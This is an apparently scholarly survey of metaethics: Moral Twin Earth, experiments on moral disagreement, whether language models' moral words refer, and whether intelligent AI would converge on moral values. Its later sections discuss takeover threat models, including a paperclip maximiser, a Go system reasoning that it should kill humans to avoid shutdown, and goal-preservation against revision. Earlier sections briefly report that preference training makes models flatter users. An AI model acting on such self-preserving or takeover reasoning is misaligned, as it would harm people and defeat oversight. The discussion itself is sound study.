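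FORRT's replication atlas, in its entry *Folk Moral Relativism*, lists one attempt to repeat the study, in 2018, and counts it as a success. But Sousa, Allard and Piazza (2021) found in *Folk moral objectivism* that most people went back to saying that only one side could be right after changes to the extraterrestrial version. They think people are objectivists about harmful actions that seem unjust. In *Children's developing metaethical judgments*, a study of 136 children, nine-year-olds were more likely to say that both sides could be right when one was an extraterrestrial, but four- and six-year-olds were not. Adults may also have motives for their answers that are unrelated to meaning. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues argue in *Signaling (in)tolerance* that answers to such questions can serve as social signals, so someone may say that both sides could be right in order to appear tolerant.

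If the original result holds, it counts against the view that everyone who uses moral words refers to the same thing, or at least against the claim that ordinary people take this for granted. It is what we would expect if a word's reference varied with the speaker's community. But people who think that W and R talk past each other accept such variation, and so do people who think that W and R refer to different things and still disagree. Deciding between these views required asking about disagreement directly.

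### Disagreement when nobody need be wrong

Khoo and Knobe did this with the stabbing story in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics* (2018). Their 521 participants read about Jim, who thinks the stabbing was wrong, and a speaker who says it wasn't. Some rated the claim that at least one of these judgements must be incorrect, and others rated the claim that the two speakers disagree. The table compares the average ratings with those from the New York study.

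| Claim rated from 1 to 7 | Same culture | Other culture | Extraterrestrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one must be wrong (Sarkissian and colleagues) | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| At least one must be incorrect (Khoo and Knobe) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| The speakers disagree (Khoo and Knobe) | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

As the speakers became less alike, participants became less sure that one of them had to be incorrect, but remained confident that they disagreed. An earlier experiment with 248 people gave a similar result when the experimenters asked whether Jim could appropriately reject the other claim by saying "No". In a third experiment, with 299 people, the average ratings for the Pentar were 5.1 for whether "No" was appropriate and 3.7 for whether someone must be incorrect. When the argument was about Napoleon's helicopter, the averages were 5.6 and 5.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance.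 The gap therefore seems to depend on something about moral claims.

Khoo and Knobe don't assume that the participants were right. They compare their method to asking people about a speaker in one place who says "The speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second" and a speaker elsewhere who denies it. Someone who knew no physics might answer that both could be correct. That answer would be false, but it would still show that the person understood how "here" works.

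These experiments most strongly support people who deny premise 3, which says that people whose words refer to different properties don't genuinely disagree. Horgan and Timmons infer a shared meaning from the disagreement, but many participants seem not to make that inference. The experiments also count against the view that W and R talk past each other, since people still see a disagreement when the speakers are as different as a student and a pentagon-lover. However, each participant rated only one of the two claims. The averages suggest that many people would accept that the speakers disagree and deny that either must be wrong, but they don't show how many would do so if asked about both. The average of 4.2 is also only slightly above the midpoint, so participants in that study were divided about whether one side had to be incorrect.

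### The test that is still missing

None of these studies tests Moral Twin Earth. Twin Earthers deliberate, praise and blame much as we do, whereas Pentars are so strange that participants may have doubted whether they had a morality. The experimenters also didn't tell participants what regulated anyone's moral words. A direct test would describe two communities that give a word the same practical role but use it to track different properties, and would make clear that everyone knows the relevant facts. Participants would say whether the speakers disagreed, whether one of them must have a false belief, and whether their words meant the same. A matching story about water would show whether participants treated moral words differently from "water".

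The nearest thing to such a test concerns the comparison between moral words and "water". *A dose of reality for moral twin earth* (Wisdom 2021) notes that nobody had checked whether competent speakers uniformly treat natural kind words such as "water" as rigid, and presents evidence that they don't. *Water is and is not H2O* (Tobia, Newman and Knobe) similarly argues that people recognise one sense in which the liquid on Twin Earth is water and another in which it isn't. These results weaken any argument that relies on a sharp contrast between "water" and "right", including Horgan and Timmons's repair of Moore's open question argument. They weaken the four-premise version less, since it doesn't mention water.

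Dowell's objection would be a problem even for a well-designed test. If the extraterrestrial speaks English, whether Jim can reply "No" is a normal question about English usage, and participants' answers are legitimate data. But then "right" is the same word for both speakers, and the story no longer matches Moral Twin Earth. If the extraterrestrial speaks another language, participants have to compare an English word with a foreign one, and Dowell thinks they have no special ability to do that.

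### The patient who doesn't know which planet is home

In *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, Sinhababu avoids this difficulty by dropping the conversation between speakers from two planets. He asks you to imagine waking in hospital after a spaceship crash. An alien nurse tells you that you come from either C-Earth, where total happiness causally regulates moral words, or D-Earth, where treating others as ends in themselves causally regulates them. You tell her that it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five people from a trolley. She warns you that your moral judgement may be damaged, and later reports that your ship came from C-Earth.

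If Boyd's theory is correct, you can now work out the answer:

1. Your word "right" refers to the property that regulates its use in your community.
2. Your community is C-Earth, where that property is the production of the most total happiness.
3. Pushing the man would produce the most total happiness.
4. Pushing him is therefore right, and your opposite verdict is a symptom of your injury.

Most people would probably refuse to draw this conclusion from a report about where the ship came from. Yet they would accept the same reasoning about water. If you told the nurse that water is H2O, and then learned that the crash had scrambled your knowledge of chemistry and that XYZ regulates the word "water" on your home planet, you would accept that water is XYZ. The same is true of names. If you identified the shorter of two people in a photograph as your friend Ben, and then learned that your memory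 was damaged and that your use of "Ben" had always depended on the taller one, you would accept that Ben is the taller one. A naturalist who applies the causal theory to all three words has to explain why "right" seems to behave differently.

The judgement that pushing the man is wrong concerns an action, not the meaning of a word, so it is the same kind of judgement as "XYZ isn't water". Dowell can still reply that on Millikan's theory neither kind is evidence. Sinhababu answers that Millikan's theory also implies that XYZ isn't water, so our judgement is accurate there, and it is hard to see why it should fail in such a similar case. This answer is weaker than it looks, because one correct verdict doesn't show that a method is reliable. But Dowell still has to explain separately why our judgement about the hospital case is mistaken.

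A naturalist could argue that readers know the word "right" from Earth, and may be judging the push by their own meaning of the word instead of the patient's. Their verdict could then be true in our language and irrelevant to what the patient's word refers to. But readers also know "water" from Earth, and they seem to have no difficulty taking the patient's perspective when the question is about chemistry.

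Several replies to Horgan and Timmons don't apply to the patient, who has nobody to negotiate with about how to use "right" and nobody to talk past. Even Dogramaci's view seems to imply that pushing the man is right, because on that view the patient's community determines which moral concept the patient has. Separating what is right from what to do doesn't help either, because the patient would have to think that pushing the man is morally right after all, and add "I'm still against pushing the fat man." Sinhababu objects that the patient would be giving up a moral belief too quickly.

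The case doesn't count against theories on which the patient's origin is irrelevant. If "right" refers to some especially deep property, or to whatever the best moral theory identifies, the nurse's news doesn't settle whether it is right to push someone off a bridge. Expressivists can also say that the patient still has to decide what to think about pushing people off bridges.

Utilitarian readers may find it easy to accept that pushing the man is right, so for them Sinhababu replaces C-Earth with K-Earth, where people use "right" for killing strangers. This makes the conclusion harder to accept, but it also makes it less certain that "right" on K-Earth is a moral word, since Boyd identifies moral words partly by their connection with what helps and harms people. Sinhababu's other case, Grim Arc, doesn't depend on another planet. He imagines someone who hopes that future morality will favour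 happiness and respect for everyone, and then sees openly racist and sexist politicians win power. Concern for happiness and respect might turn out to have been a brief interruption, with racial, class and gender hierarchies regulating moral words over the whole of history. Boyd might doubt that this could happen, but his causal theory implies that those hierarchies would be right if it did.

### A thinker who changes planets

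Hambly's argument in *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* also concerns one person, but it is about whether that person's thoughts keep the same content. It adapts a case by Paul Boghossian in which Peter moves from Earth to Putnam's Twin Earth without knowing it. After a while he has two concepts that he takes to be one. He uses one to think about the local liquid and the other to remember the liquid back home. If he reasons that there is water in this lake and there was water in the lake back home, so there is water in both, his premises are about different liquids without his realizing it.

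Hambly's Simon moves instead to a planet where a different property regulates "ought", although the word plays the same part in deliberation, advice and criticism. He joins in the local practice, and then reasons as follows:

1. James, whom he met on the new planet, did what he ought to do.
2. John, whom he remembers from Earth, did what he ought to do.
3. So James and John have each done what they ought to do at least once.

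According to a causal theory, Simon's "ought" refers to one property in the first line and another in the second, so his argument is invalid. Hambly thinks it is highly plausible that the argument is valid and that the causal theory is therefore wrong about "ought".

An obvious objection is that Simon would notice people applying "ought" in unfamiliar ways and conclude that they had a different concept. Hambly replies that we don't usually draw this conclusion about people on Earth who disagree with us about what they ought to do. Another objection is that a single deep property attracts the reference of "ought" on both planets. Hambly doubts that naturalists can identify one. For example, a naturalist might say that justice is a deep property because it explains why some societies are stable. But societies that are just by Kantian standards and those that are just by utilitarian standards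 would both avoid gross inequality, so either kind of justice could explain their stability equally well.

Hambly says that the argument avoids Dowell's objection because it makes no claim about disagreement or about speakers of another language. That is true, but the argument still relies on a judgement about whether a word keeps its meaning. Peter can't tell by introspection that his word "water" has acquired a second reference, and Hambly admits that it is less clear whether Peter's argument is valid. A naturalist could say that Simon's "ought" also changes in a way he can't notice, and that our confidence in his argument shows only how natural it seems from the speaker's point of view. This reply is harder to give to Sinhababu's case, because the patient has to judge only whether to push a man off a bridge.

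## What the moral words of an AI system refer to

Systems W and R are simple by design, because M alone governs W's use of "right" and C alone governs R's. In pretraining, a real language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of mostly human-written text. Its developers then tune it, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that comply with a written specification. Either pretraining or tuning might determine what the model's moral words refer to, or the words might not refer to anything. Two models that learned from much the same text could resemble W and R only if tuning can give the same English word a different reference in each.

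### Inheriting a word from the people who wrote the text

Externalists hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, as Putnam's story about water suggests. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to language models. They compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. Ants crawling through sand might leave marks that happen to look like it, or Luke, who is taking a logic class, might text it to a friend after reading it in a very short article. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved the result, but Luke, unlike the ants, has still said something about Peano. Luke knows nothing else about Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel, but he can refer to Peano because he picked up the name from people whose use of it traces back to Peano himself.

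Suppose a language model learned the name from the same article. Sceptics object that the model learns only from strings of symbols, which can't by themselves determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people wrote these strings while referring to Peano, apples or water, and that the model may inherit the reference without knowing this history, as Luke did.

Mandelkern and Linzen's examples are names and words like "water", but their idea extends easily to moral words. When a model uses "right", the word refers to whatever it refers to for the people the model learned from. Two models with opposed moral views would then be like Putnam and Nozick, who learned "wrong" from the same community. If the human word refers to a single property, at least one of the models has a false moral belief. If people already use "right" for several properties, the models inherit that confusion.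 Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could make its reference indeterminate, though they think the same is true of people on a smaller scale. And if expressivists are correct that "right" doesn't work by referring to a property, a model has no reference to inherit and could at most take over the word's practical role.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history can't fix its reference by itself. Our word "water" refers to H2O and not to XYZ partly because H2O figures in the word's history and XYZ doesn't. But every sample of H2O contains oxygen, so oxygen figures in that history too, and "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Ostertag argues that we can't explain this by saying that people defer to chemists, because chemists don't apply the word only to pure samples of H2O. They also ask for a glass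 of water at lunch, and even in the laboratory what they count as water varies with the experiment.

The difficulty looks worse for "right". In most of the cases people have written about, the action they called right probably did some good and broke no serious rule. Welfare and respect for constraints therefore occur together in the word's history, and no experts isolate one from the other as chemists isolate a pure substance.

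Mandelkern and Linzen could answer that a model doesn't have to solve this problem, because something already makes "water" refer to H2O and not to oxygen when people use it, and the model inherits that reference. Ostertag thinks that inheriting a reference takes an intention. He follows Kripke, who held that someone who learns a name has to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you don't have that intention, so you aren't talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have even an implicit intention of this kind, and warn against demanding more of models than of children.

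Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, deny that a speaker must intend to use a name as other people do in order to refer with it. They imagine an anarchist, Alfred, whose neighbour explains that the noise at night comes from a baby called Alpha. Alfred has read Kripke and refuses on principle to have this intention. When he complains that Alpha screams too much, he is still complaining about the baby. Ostertag accepts that if this view is correct, or if models can have the intention after all, their words could in principle refer. But Alfred lacks only that intention and has many others, such as wanting the baby to be quiet, so his case doesn't show that a speaker with no intentions could refer to anyone.

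### What tuning would make "right" refer to

We can apply Boyd's condition to a tuned model by comparing how it uses "right" after pretraining with how it uses the word after tuning. We then ask which property the changes tend to make its statements about what is right true of.

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers to moral questions. In each pair, one answer says that the option with the most welfare is right. The raters prefer that answer in 940 pairs, but in the other 60 they prefer the alternative because it is better written or hides a harm. A model that always used "right" for M would go against the raters in those 60 pairs, and tuning would push it away from M each time, whereas a model that always matched the raters' approval would need no correction. So on Boyd's condition, "right" would come to refer to what these raters approve of.

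Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers the raters would prefer, and then tune the system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Where the reward model is wrong about the raters, tuning moves the system's statements toward answers that score highly, even if the raters would have disliked them. The property that most directly regulates the system's use of a moral word is then a fact about the reward model.

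The result changes if we count more of what the developers do. Suppose they audit the 60 pairs, find that the preferred answer hid a harm in 50 of them, reverse those labels and tune the model again. A model that tracked M would now match the labels in 990 pairs. The auditors act like the assayers who expose a lump of pyrite, and with their corrections the process brings the model's statements closer to M than the raters alone would have. But if the auditors reversed the labels because they judged the answers morally wrong, the process tends toward whatever the auditors' word "wrong" refers to. Boyd's theory then leads back to the idea that the model's moral words get their reference from people.

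The correct result depends on what counts as the practice. Boyd described communities that correct themselves over centuries. Once developers stop changing a model's parameters, most of the correction happens between versions, so the practice might be a single round of tuning or the developers' work over many years. The same word in the same model can have a different reference depending on which we choose.

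A written specification raises the same question. Suppose its list of rules forbids revealing personal data, and the tuned model therefore refuses to tell an ambulance crew a patient's blood type. Developers who treat the specification as final will reward the refusal, and the model's "right" will come to fit compliance with the list, as R's fits C. If they instead think the refusal was wrong, they will rewrite the rule, and the list is only their current guess about something else. R resembles a model whose developers never rewrite the list. But even a fixed list uses English words such as "deceive", and R's verdicts can't be about deception unless that word gets its reference from somewhere, presumably from human usage.

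If each round of tuning fixed what "right" refers to, the results would be odd. When raters failed to notice a fraud, the model's statement that committing the fraud was right would be true. Suppose also that two companies start from the same pretrained model but hire different raters, who disagree about 20 pairs in 1,000. The two tuned models would use "right" to refer to different properties, so they wouldn't contradict each other about those 20 pairs. Two people whose parents taught them slightly different morals would be in the same position, yet we take such people to disagree.

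*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2024) adapts externalist theories, removing the parts that apply only to humans, to explain how humans and AI systems could understand each other. On this view, a system can denote the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. We might use this principle to weigh pretraining against tuning. Pretraining contains far more uses of "right" than tuning does, which favours the human reference. But tuning comes later and has more influence on which moral statements the model makes, so it isn't obvious which source is dominant.

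### Outputs that may not be judgements

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject both accounts. They argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions. To support the first premise, they imagine Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window." Whether her sentence is about an animal or sports equipment depends on which she had in mind, even if everyone else can see that the thing in the window is a cricket bat. "Right" is also ambiguous. It can mean "correct" or "the opposite of left", and in moral talk it can mean "permitted" or "the thing to do".

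They defend the second premise partly by describing how models process text. A model breaks its input into short strings of characters and assigns each string a number, and the string "bat" gets the same number in a sentence about caves as in a sentence about cricket. This is true only of the first step. The model then combines the representation of each string with information from the words around it, so the two occurrences of "bat" soon have different representations. A model can therefore distinguish the two senses, although this doesn't amount to an intention.

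Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument that doesn't depend on these details. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and suppose that its text has the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on this text would have the same parameters as one trained on ours. They conclude that a model's output isn't sensitive to what its training text means. An externalist can accept the example, because Putnam's two Oscars are also internally identical and still refer to different liquids with the word "water". The remaining dispute is over whether a model takes part in a community's use of words as the Oscars do.

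If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are correct, people who read a model's answers give them an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. W and R would then have no moral beliefs and would not contradict each other, though two readers would if one accepted W's verdict and the other accepted R's. The systems might still interfere with each other, just as two chess programs can play for opposite results without either of them meaning anything.

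Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, asks a different question, which is when a system's moral outputs belong to the system and not to the people who built it. Lu calls the first possibility an AI's "own ethics" and proposes three conditions for it:

- *Moral reasoning.* The system can work out which moral principles it ought to follow, as well as apply principles that someone has supplied.
- *Moral intentionality.* It intends to do what is right according to principles that it reached by its own reasoning. A self-driving car that avoids pedestrians because engineers programmed it to do so doesn't meet this condition.
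- *Moral reflection.* It can examine its own moral framework and revise it on finding an inconsistency. A military drone that gets better in simulations at not killing medics, because it loses points when it kills them, has only learned to earn more points.

These conditions don't require consciousness or feelings. Lu thinks we may credit a system with its own ethics when these capacities explain its behaviour better than imposed rules or training do. Lu compares two game-playing programs. People attributed Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov to its enormous search and the rules its designers had given it. When AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, it made moves that professionals later studied and adopted, and people began to credit it with insight into the game.

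Lu holds that current language models fail all three conditions, because they produce moral sentences by predicting text and by following what developers and raters have rewarded. The comparison with AlphaGo weakens this argument. Lu grants that AlphaGo chooses whichever move most increases its chance of winning, and still credits it with understanding Go. If training for a score can produce understanding of Go, then training a language model for a score doesn't show that it can't reason about morality. We would have to look at what the model can do, for example whether it notices that two of its principles conflict in a case nobody prepared it for, then revises one and acts on the revision.

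The description of W and R leaves out where their principles came from. If engineers wrote the principle of welfare into W and the constraints into R, then on Lu's view the systems' verdicts extend the engineers' ethics. Any moral disagreement would be between two groups of people, and they could have the same disagreement without the systems.

Lu also suggests that what counts as natural may differ between humans and AI systems. For humans, natural facts include facts about neurons, hormones, beliefs and institutions. Lu says the basic entities for an AI system are things like weight matrices, learning algorithms and reward signals, and a property is natural for the system if it can be specified entirely in those terms. Empathy would then be natural for us but not for the system. This would complicate naturalist realism, since anyone who identified rightness with a natural property would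 have to specify whose notion of "natural" they were using.

A naturalist has good reason to resist Lu's suggestion, because on the usual definition a fact is natural if scientific methods can discover it, whatever the investigator is made of. Humans can study weight matrices although they have none, and an AI system can study hormones and human welfare. The suggestion is more plausible as a point about access. A system that receives a reward signal thousands of times a day and learns about people's welfare only from reports may be much better placed to track the signal than their welfare, and on Boyd's condition that could affect what its words refer to.

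### Evidence that could decide between the accounts

Deference to correction is one kind of evidence about what a system's moral words refer to. Cappelen and Deutsch distinguish epistemic deference, in which people believe what experts tell them about a subject, from semantic deference, in which people want their word to refer to whatever experts use it to refer to. A model that withdraws its approval of a drug after reading a medical trial shows only epistemic deference. W would also withdraw its approval if the trial changed W's welfare figures.

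To test for semantic deference, someone could tell W that most English speakers refuse to call a deception right merely because it yields four more units of welfare. W might answer that these speakers are mistaken about what is right, suggesting that it takes itself to be using their word. Or it might answer that by "right" it means only "yielding the most welfare", whatever anyone else means. The second answer would support the view that its word refers to M but wouldn't settle the matter, because Alfred also says that he means what he wants to mean. Lu points out that training on human preferences can make real models flatter users and avoid disagreeing with them. A model that gives up its verdict whenever someone objects isn't deferring to better speakers or better evidence, so a useful test would include bad corrections as well as good ones.

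Cases where the target of tuning differs from human usage would also help. Suppose raters consistently approved of answers that recommended a certain investment, because they didn't know it was a fraud. A researcher could then describe the fraud to the tuned model and ask whether it is right to recommend the investment. If the model answers that the raters would have approved but that recommending it is wrong, their approval doesn't regulate its use of the word in this case. If it still calls the recommendation right, and does the same in many such cases, it resembles the people who call every glittering thing "gold" even after learning some chemistry. W and R would also keep their verdicts, which makes them good examples for the view that tuning fixes reference. A real model might give mixed results, following human usage on fraud and its raters' tastes on politeness.

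Researchers can also look inside a model. At each stage of processing, a model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, and a *direction* is a particular pattern across that list. If texts about cruelty all lie far along some direction and other texts don't, that direction carries information about cruelty. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used short stories about five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) to look for such directions in 14 models. They found a direction for each concern and checked the directions against Reddit posts that people had labelled. When they added one of these directions to a model's internal numbers, the model's moral answers shifted predictably. The directions already existed after pretraining, and later training changed them only selectively.

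Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied three untuned models and included liberty as a sixth concern. The six directions were clearly distinct but had something in common. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, their average similarity was 0.26, against 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The common element might be specifically moral, but the study couldn't rule out that it was only emotional charge. Reblitz-Richardson also tested dilemmas, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The direction for a conflict between care and authority was only partly a mixture of the directions for care and for authority.

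These findings give some support to the view that models inherit their moral words. Models that have learned only from text already distinguish moral concerns much as people do, and tuning acts on these existing distinctions. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models show moral leanings before any alignment training, though it warns that consistent behaviour doesn't prove that a coherent representation underlies it.

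*Rule vs. Consequence* (October 2026) is the closest study to the difference between W and R. Its moral texts varied in whether they reasoned from rules or from consequences and in whether they judged the action acceptable. In each of three tuned models, one direction tracked the style of reasoning and another tracked the verdict, and the two were almost completely independent. So these models seem to use a single representation of "acceptable" with both kinds of reasoning. If W and R were tuned versions of one such model, they might share this representation and differ only in what activates it, like two people who share a concept of rightness but hold different theories about it. This is a guess, because the study didn't compare models with opposed moral views.

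No finding of this sort can show by itself what a word refers to, just as a scan of the two Oscars' brains in 1750 wouldn't have shown which liquid each was talking about. Internal evidence is more useful for finding out what a model responds to. If the verdict direction in a tuned model followed the raters' approval even when the model had other information showing they had been fooled, that would be a reason to think their approval regulates the word.

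### A system that never read human text

A population of agents in a simulated world could learn to live together by trial and error, without encountering human language. They might develop two signals. They would send one after an action that makes them more willing to cooperate with the agent who did it, and the other after an action that leads them to exclude the agent responsible. An observer might translate the signals as "right" and "wrong".

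These agents did not learn their signals from human language, so the signals can refer only to what regulates them in the simulated world, or to whatever their practical role fixes, if it fixes anything. Suppose the approving signal in one world tracks how much food an action produces for everyone, and in a second world it tracks whether the action leaves other agents' stores alone. If the two populations met, their situation would match Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth almost exactly, and shared training text could not explain how they disagreed.

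It might also be wrong to translate the approving signal as "right" in the first place. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever 2024) discusses "alien" content, which humans don't or can't express, with AlphaGo as its example. The signal might track a pattern of exchanges that keeps one simulated population stable and that no human language has a word for. The translation would then be as misleading as it would be for a word that people apply only to strenuous exercise.

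A language model could gradually come to resemble these agents. Suppose its developers kept training it for years on its exchanges with other models, rewarding success at joint tasks, with no new human text and no human auditors. It would still use the English word "right", but the success of those exchanges would now regulate how it used the word. On Boyd's theory, the word's reference could eventually change, as the reference of "water" would for a traveller who settled on Twin Earth in 1750. The model and the people reading its answers might not notice the change.

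## Whether AI systems would converge on objective values

Some writers on AI expect that if there are objective moral facts, sufficiently intelligent systems will discover them and act on them. If so, no two highly intelligent systems would stay as far apart as W and R. But "convergence" can mean that different systems come to hold the same moral beliefs, to have the same motives or to choose the same actions, and they could converge in one of these ways without the others. An argument that starts with moral facts and ends with systems acting in harmony needs four steps:

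- *Shared reference.* The systems' moral words pick out the same property, so there is one subject for all of them to learn about.
- *Reliable moral knowledge.* Greater intelligence leads to true beliefs about that property.
- *Motivation.* Systems that have this knowledge want to act on it, and want this more than they want anything that conflicts with it.
- *Compatible action.* The things they are motivated to do can all be done together.

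Two AI systems could agree about morality and still act in conflict. Suppose two medical systems each look after one patient, and both patients need the same donated kidney. If both systems correctly believe that a carer ought to put its own patient first, and act on that belief, they will compete for the kidney.

The argument as a whole is also less certain than any of its four steps. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, there would be about a 41 per cent chance that all four held.

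### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known objection to convergence is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated in 2012. It holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. In the standard example, a system that far exceeds people in virtually every kind of thinking has the single final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, so it turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips.

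In its weakest form, the thesis is only that such a system is possible. Someone who expects convergence can accept this and still hold that almost all superintelligent systems would be different. In its stronger forms, the thesis is that high intelligence constrains an agent's final goals very little, or that combining intelligence with an odd goal is no harder than combining it with a good one.

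*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the thesis borrows an assumption from classical decision theory, which uses separate variables for what an agent knows and what it wants. This is a fair reason not to infer the thesis from the mathematics. But even if knowledge and values depend on each other in real minds, more knowledge need not lead to *moral* values.

An essay posted online, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, argues for exactly that:

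1. There are true moral facts.
2. Greater intelligence tends to produce truer beliefs.
3. So greater intelligence tends to produce truer moral beliefs.
4. Moral beliefs constrain final goals, because believing that something is wrong is a good reason and a motive not to do it.
5. So the final goals of superintelligent agents will probably fit their moral beliefs, which will probably be true.
6. So superintelligent agents will probably be moral.

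The essay doesn't give enough support for the step from line 2 to line 3. Intelligence improves an agent's beliefs about subjects on which it has evidence, but a brilliant detective in a sealed room still doesn't know whether it is raining. Street's worry about evolution also applies to AI systems, since training might select for moral opinions that please raters, whether or not those opinions are true.

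Line 4 links moral judgement to motivation, and the essay concedes that a strong externalist would reject it. Externalists hold that someone can sincerely judge an act wrong without being at all motivated to avoid it, while internalists hold that moral judgement necessarily motivates. The essay's first defence is that an ideally rational agent who judges something wrong has a decisive reason not to make it a final goal. Its second, more modest defence is that a sufficiently rational agent will have *some* motive to avoid it. The essay grants that other motives could outweigh this one, so the second defence doesn't guarantee good behaviour. One commenter adds that a system barely able to disempower humanity might be far less intelligent than it would need to be to gain moral knowledge.

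Some evidence bears on the link between intelligence and moral knowledge. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported Nazi Germany. But many of them, including Einstein, were Jewish and had reasons to oppose the Nazis that required no special moral insight.

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) measured how often nine language models gave way to misleading pressure. More capable models gave way less often on factual questions (a correlation of −0.78), but capability made no difference on moral questions (0.03), which is not what line 3 would lead us to expect. However, even without pressure, the models' answers to the moral questions matched the benchmark's labels only about half the time, so it is unclear how well those labels represent moral knowledge.

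### Knowing what is right without changing course

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) discusses another argument for convergence, made by the philosophers Müller and Cannon. They point out that people who warn about superintelligent AI use "intelligence" in two senses. When these people predict that such a system would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, which covers every kind of thinking that people do. When they say that intelligence can be combined with any goal, they mean only skill at achieving goals. Müller and Cannon argue that a system with superhuman general intelligence would also be superhuman at ethics, so it would presumably see that killing everyone for the sake of paperclips is wrong and choose a better goal.

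Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent system that plays Go. Its critics readily suppose that it will think "I cannot win if I am turned off", and even "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances", but never "Killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal." Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that the system can have the first two thoughts but not the third.

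Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. For a system that cares only about Go, he says, "negative utility" means fewer games won. So killing everyone does not have negative utility, in the system's sense, if the number of wins stays the same.

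This reply assumes that the system's evaluative words refer to whatever serves its own goal. If the Go player's words refer to the same things as ours, it has made a moral mistake. Häggström anticipates this objection and considers two readings that don't depend on the system's goal: that killing everyone breaks more of the Ten Commandments, and that it reduces the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. The system could accept both claims and still go ahead, because it doesn't care about the commandments or the total.

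He also explains why a system would rarely give up a final goal after thinking about it. The system would have to judge any alternative by the goal it already has. In the earlier example, an organisation makes 100 decisions a year, and in ten of them the option with the most welfare breaks a constraint. W would reject R's way of choosing because it would expect to lose 40 units of welfare a year, and R would reject W's because it would expect ten more broken constraints a year.

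A system might still change its goal under pressure. Häggström imagines that a more powerful system captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser obeys, its captor will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, but if it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. The maximiser obeys because doing so will leave more paperclips in existence.

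Dung defends the orthogonality thesis in a similar way, granting that a superintelligence may know which final goals are morally adequate and be able to reconsider its own. But it usually lacks an instrumental reason to change them. If you want your football team to win, you have a reason not to acquire a goal that might make you join the other side.

Müller and Cannon could answer that people don't judge every change in their values by the values they had before. Häggström admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a system's final goal can survive whatever the system learns. That assumption would be false if moral realism were true, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn the moral truth, and learning it compelled the agent to act on it. Häggström is sceptical of this combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", but he thinks it deserves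 a probability above zero, so it would lower the risk from superintelligent AI without removing it.

### Goals that a system has to work out

In other arguments for convergence, the motivation is part of the goal. Designers might tell a system to improve human wellbeing. Unlike a system told to make paperclips of a precisely specified kind, this one would have to discover what its goal refers to, just as "water" referred to H2O before anyone knew any chemistry. Systems with the same goal could therefore converge as they learned more about it. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since the designers could have given the systems any other goal.

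For example, a system told to maximise long-term productivity for humanity might at first favour forced labour. It could then change its plan after learning that coercive economies tend to be unstable and that people invent more when they are free. But these discoveries show only that forced labour is a poor means to productivity. If it turned out to be efficient, further research would lead the system back to it, unless "for humanity" already ruled it out.

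The proposal makes motivation easier, but it depends heavily on shared reference. If designers tell two systems to do what is right, they share a target only if "right" refers to the same property for both systems. If it refers to M for one and C for the other, the systems will get better at hitting different targets.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that almost any useful goal has to be learned. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, and whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if everyone who might have used it is dead. Programmers can't answer all such questions in advance, so the system must work out its final goal itself.

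Petersen uses coherence to explain how a system could have a reason to revise its final goal. The system fits its vague goals, beliefs and plans together without treating any of them as beyond revision, much as Scrooge comes to value warm company over money. The account addresses why such a revision seems impossible at first. Any reason for it appears to come from some deeper goal, which was the system's real final goal all along, and a system that revises its goal for no reason hasn't learned anything.

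Petersen then argues that coherence leads to concern for others:

1. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its own future selves. Hortense, a character of Street's, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books an operation without anaesthetic for a Tuesday. She knows that she will want to cancel when the day comes, and has to plot against herself.
2. A software agent can copy and modify itself, so it will find no sharp line between its future selves and other agents that continue its projects.
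3. Its projects also continue those of earlier agents, including its human designers, so their goals help it work out its own.
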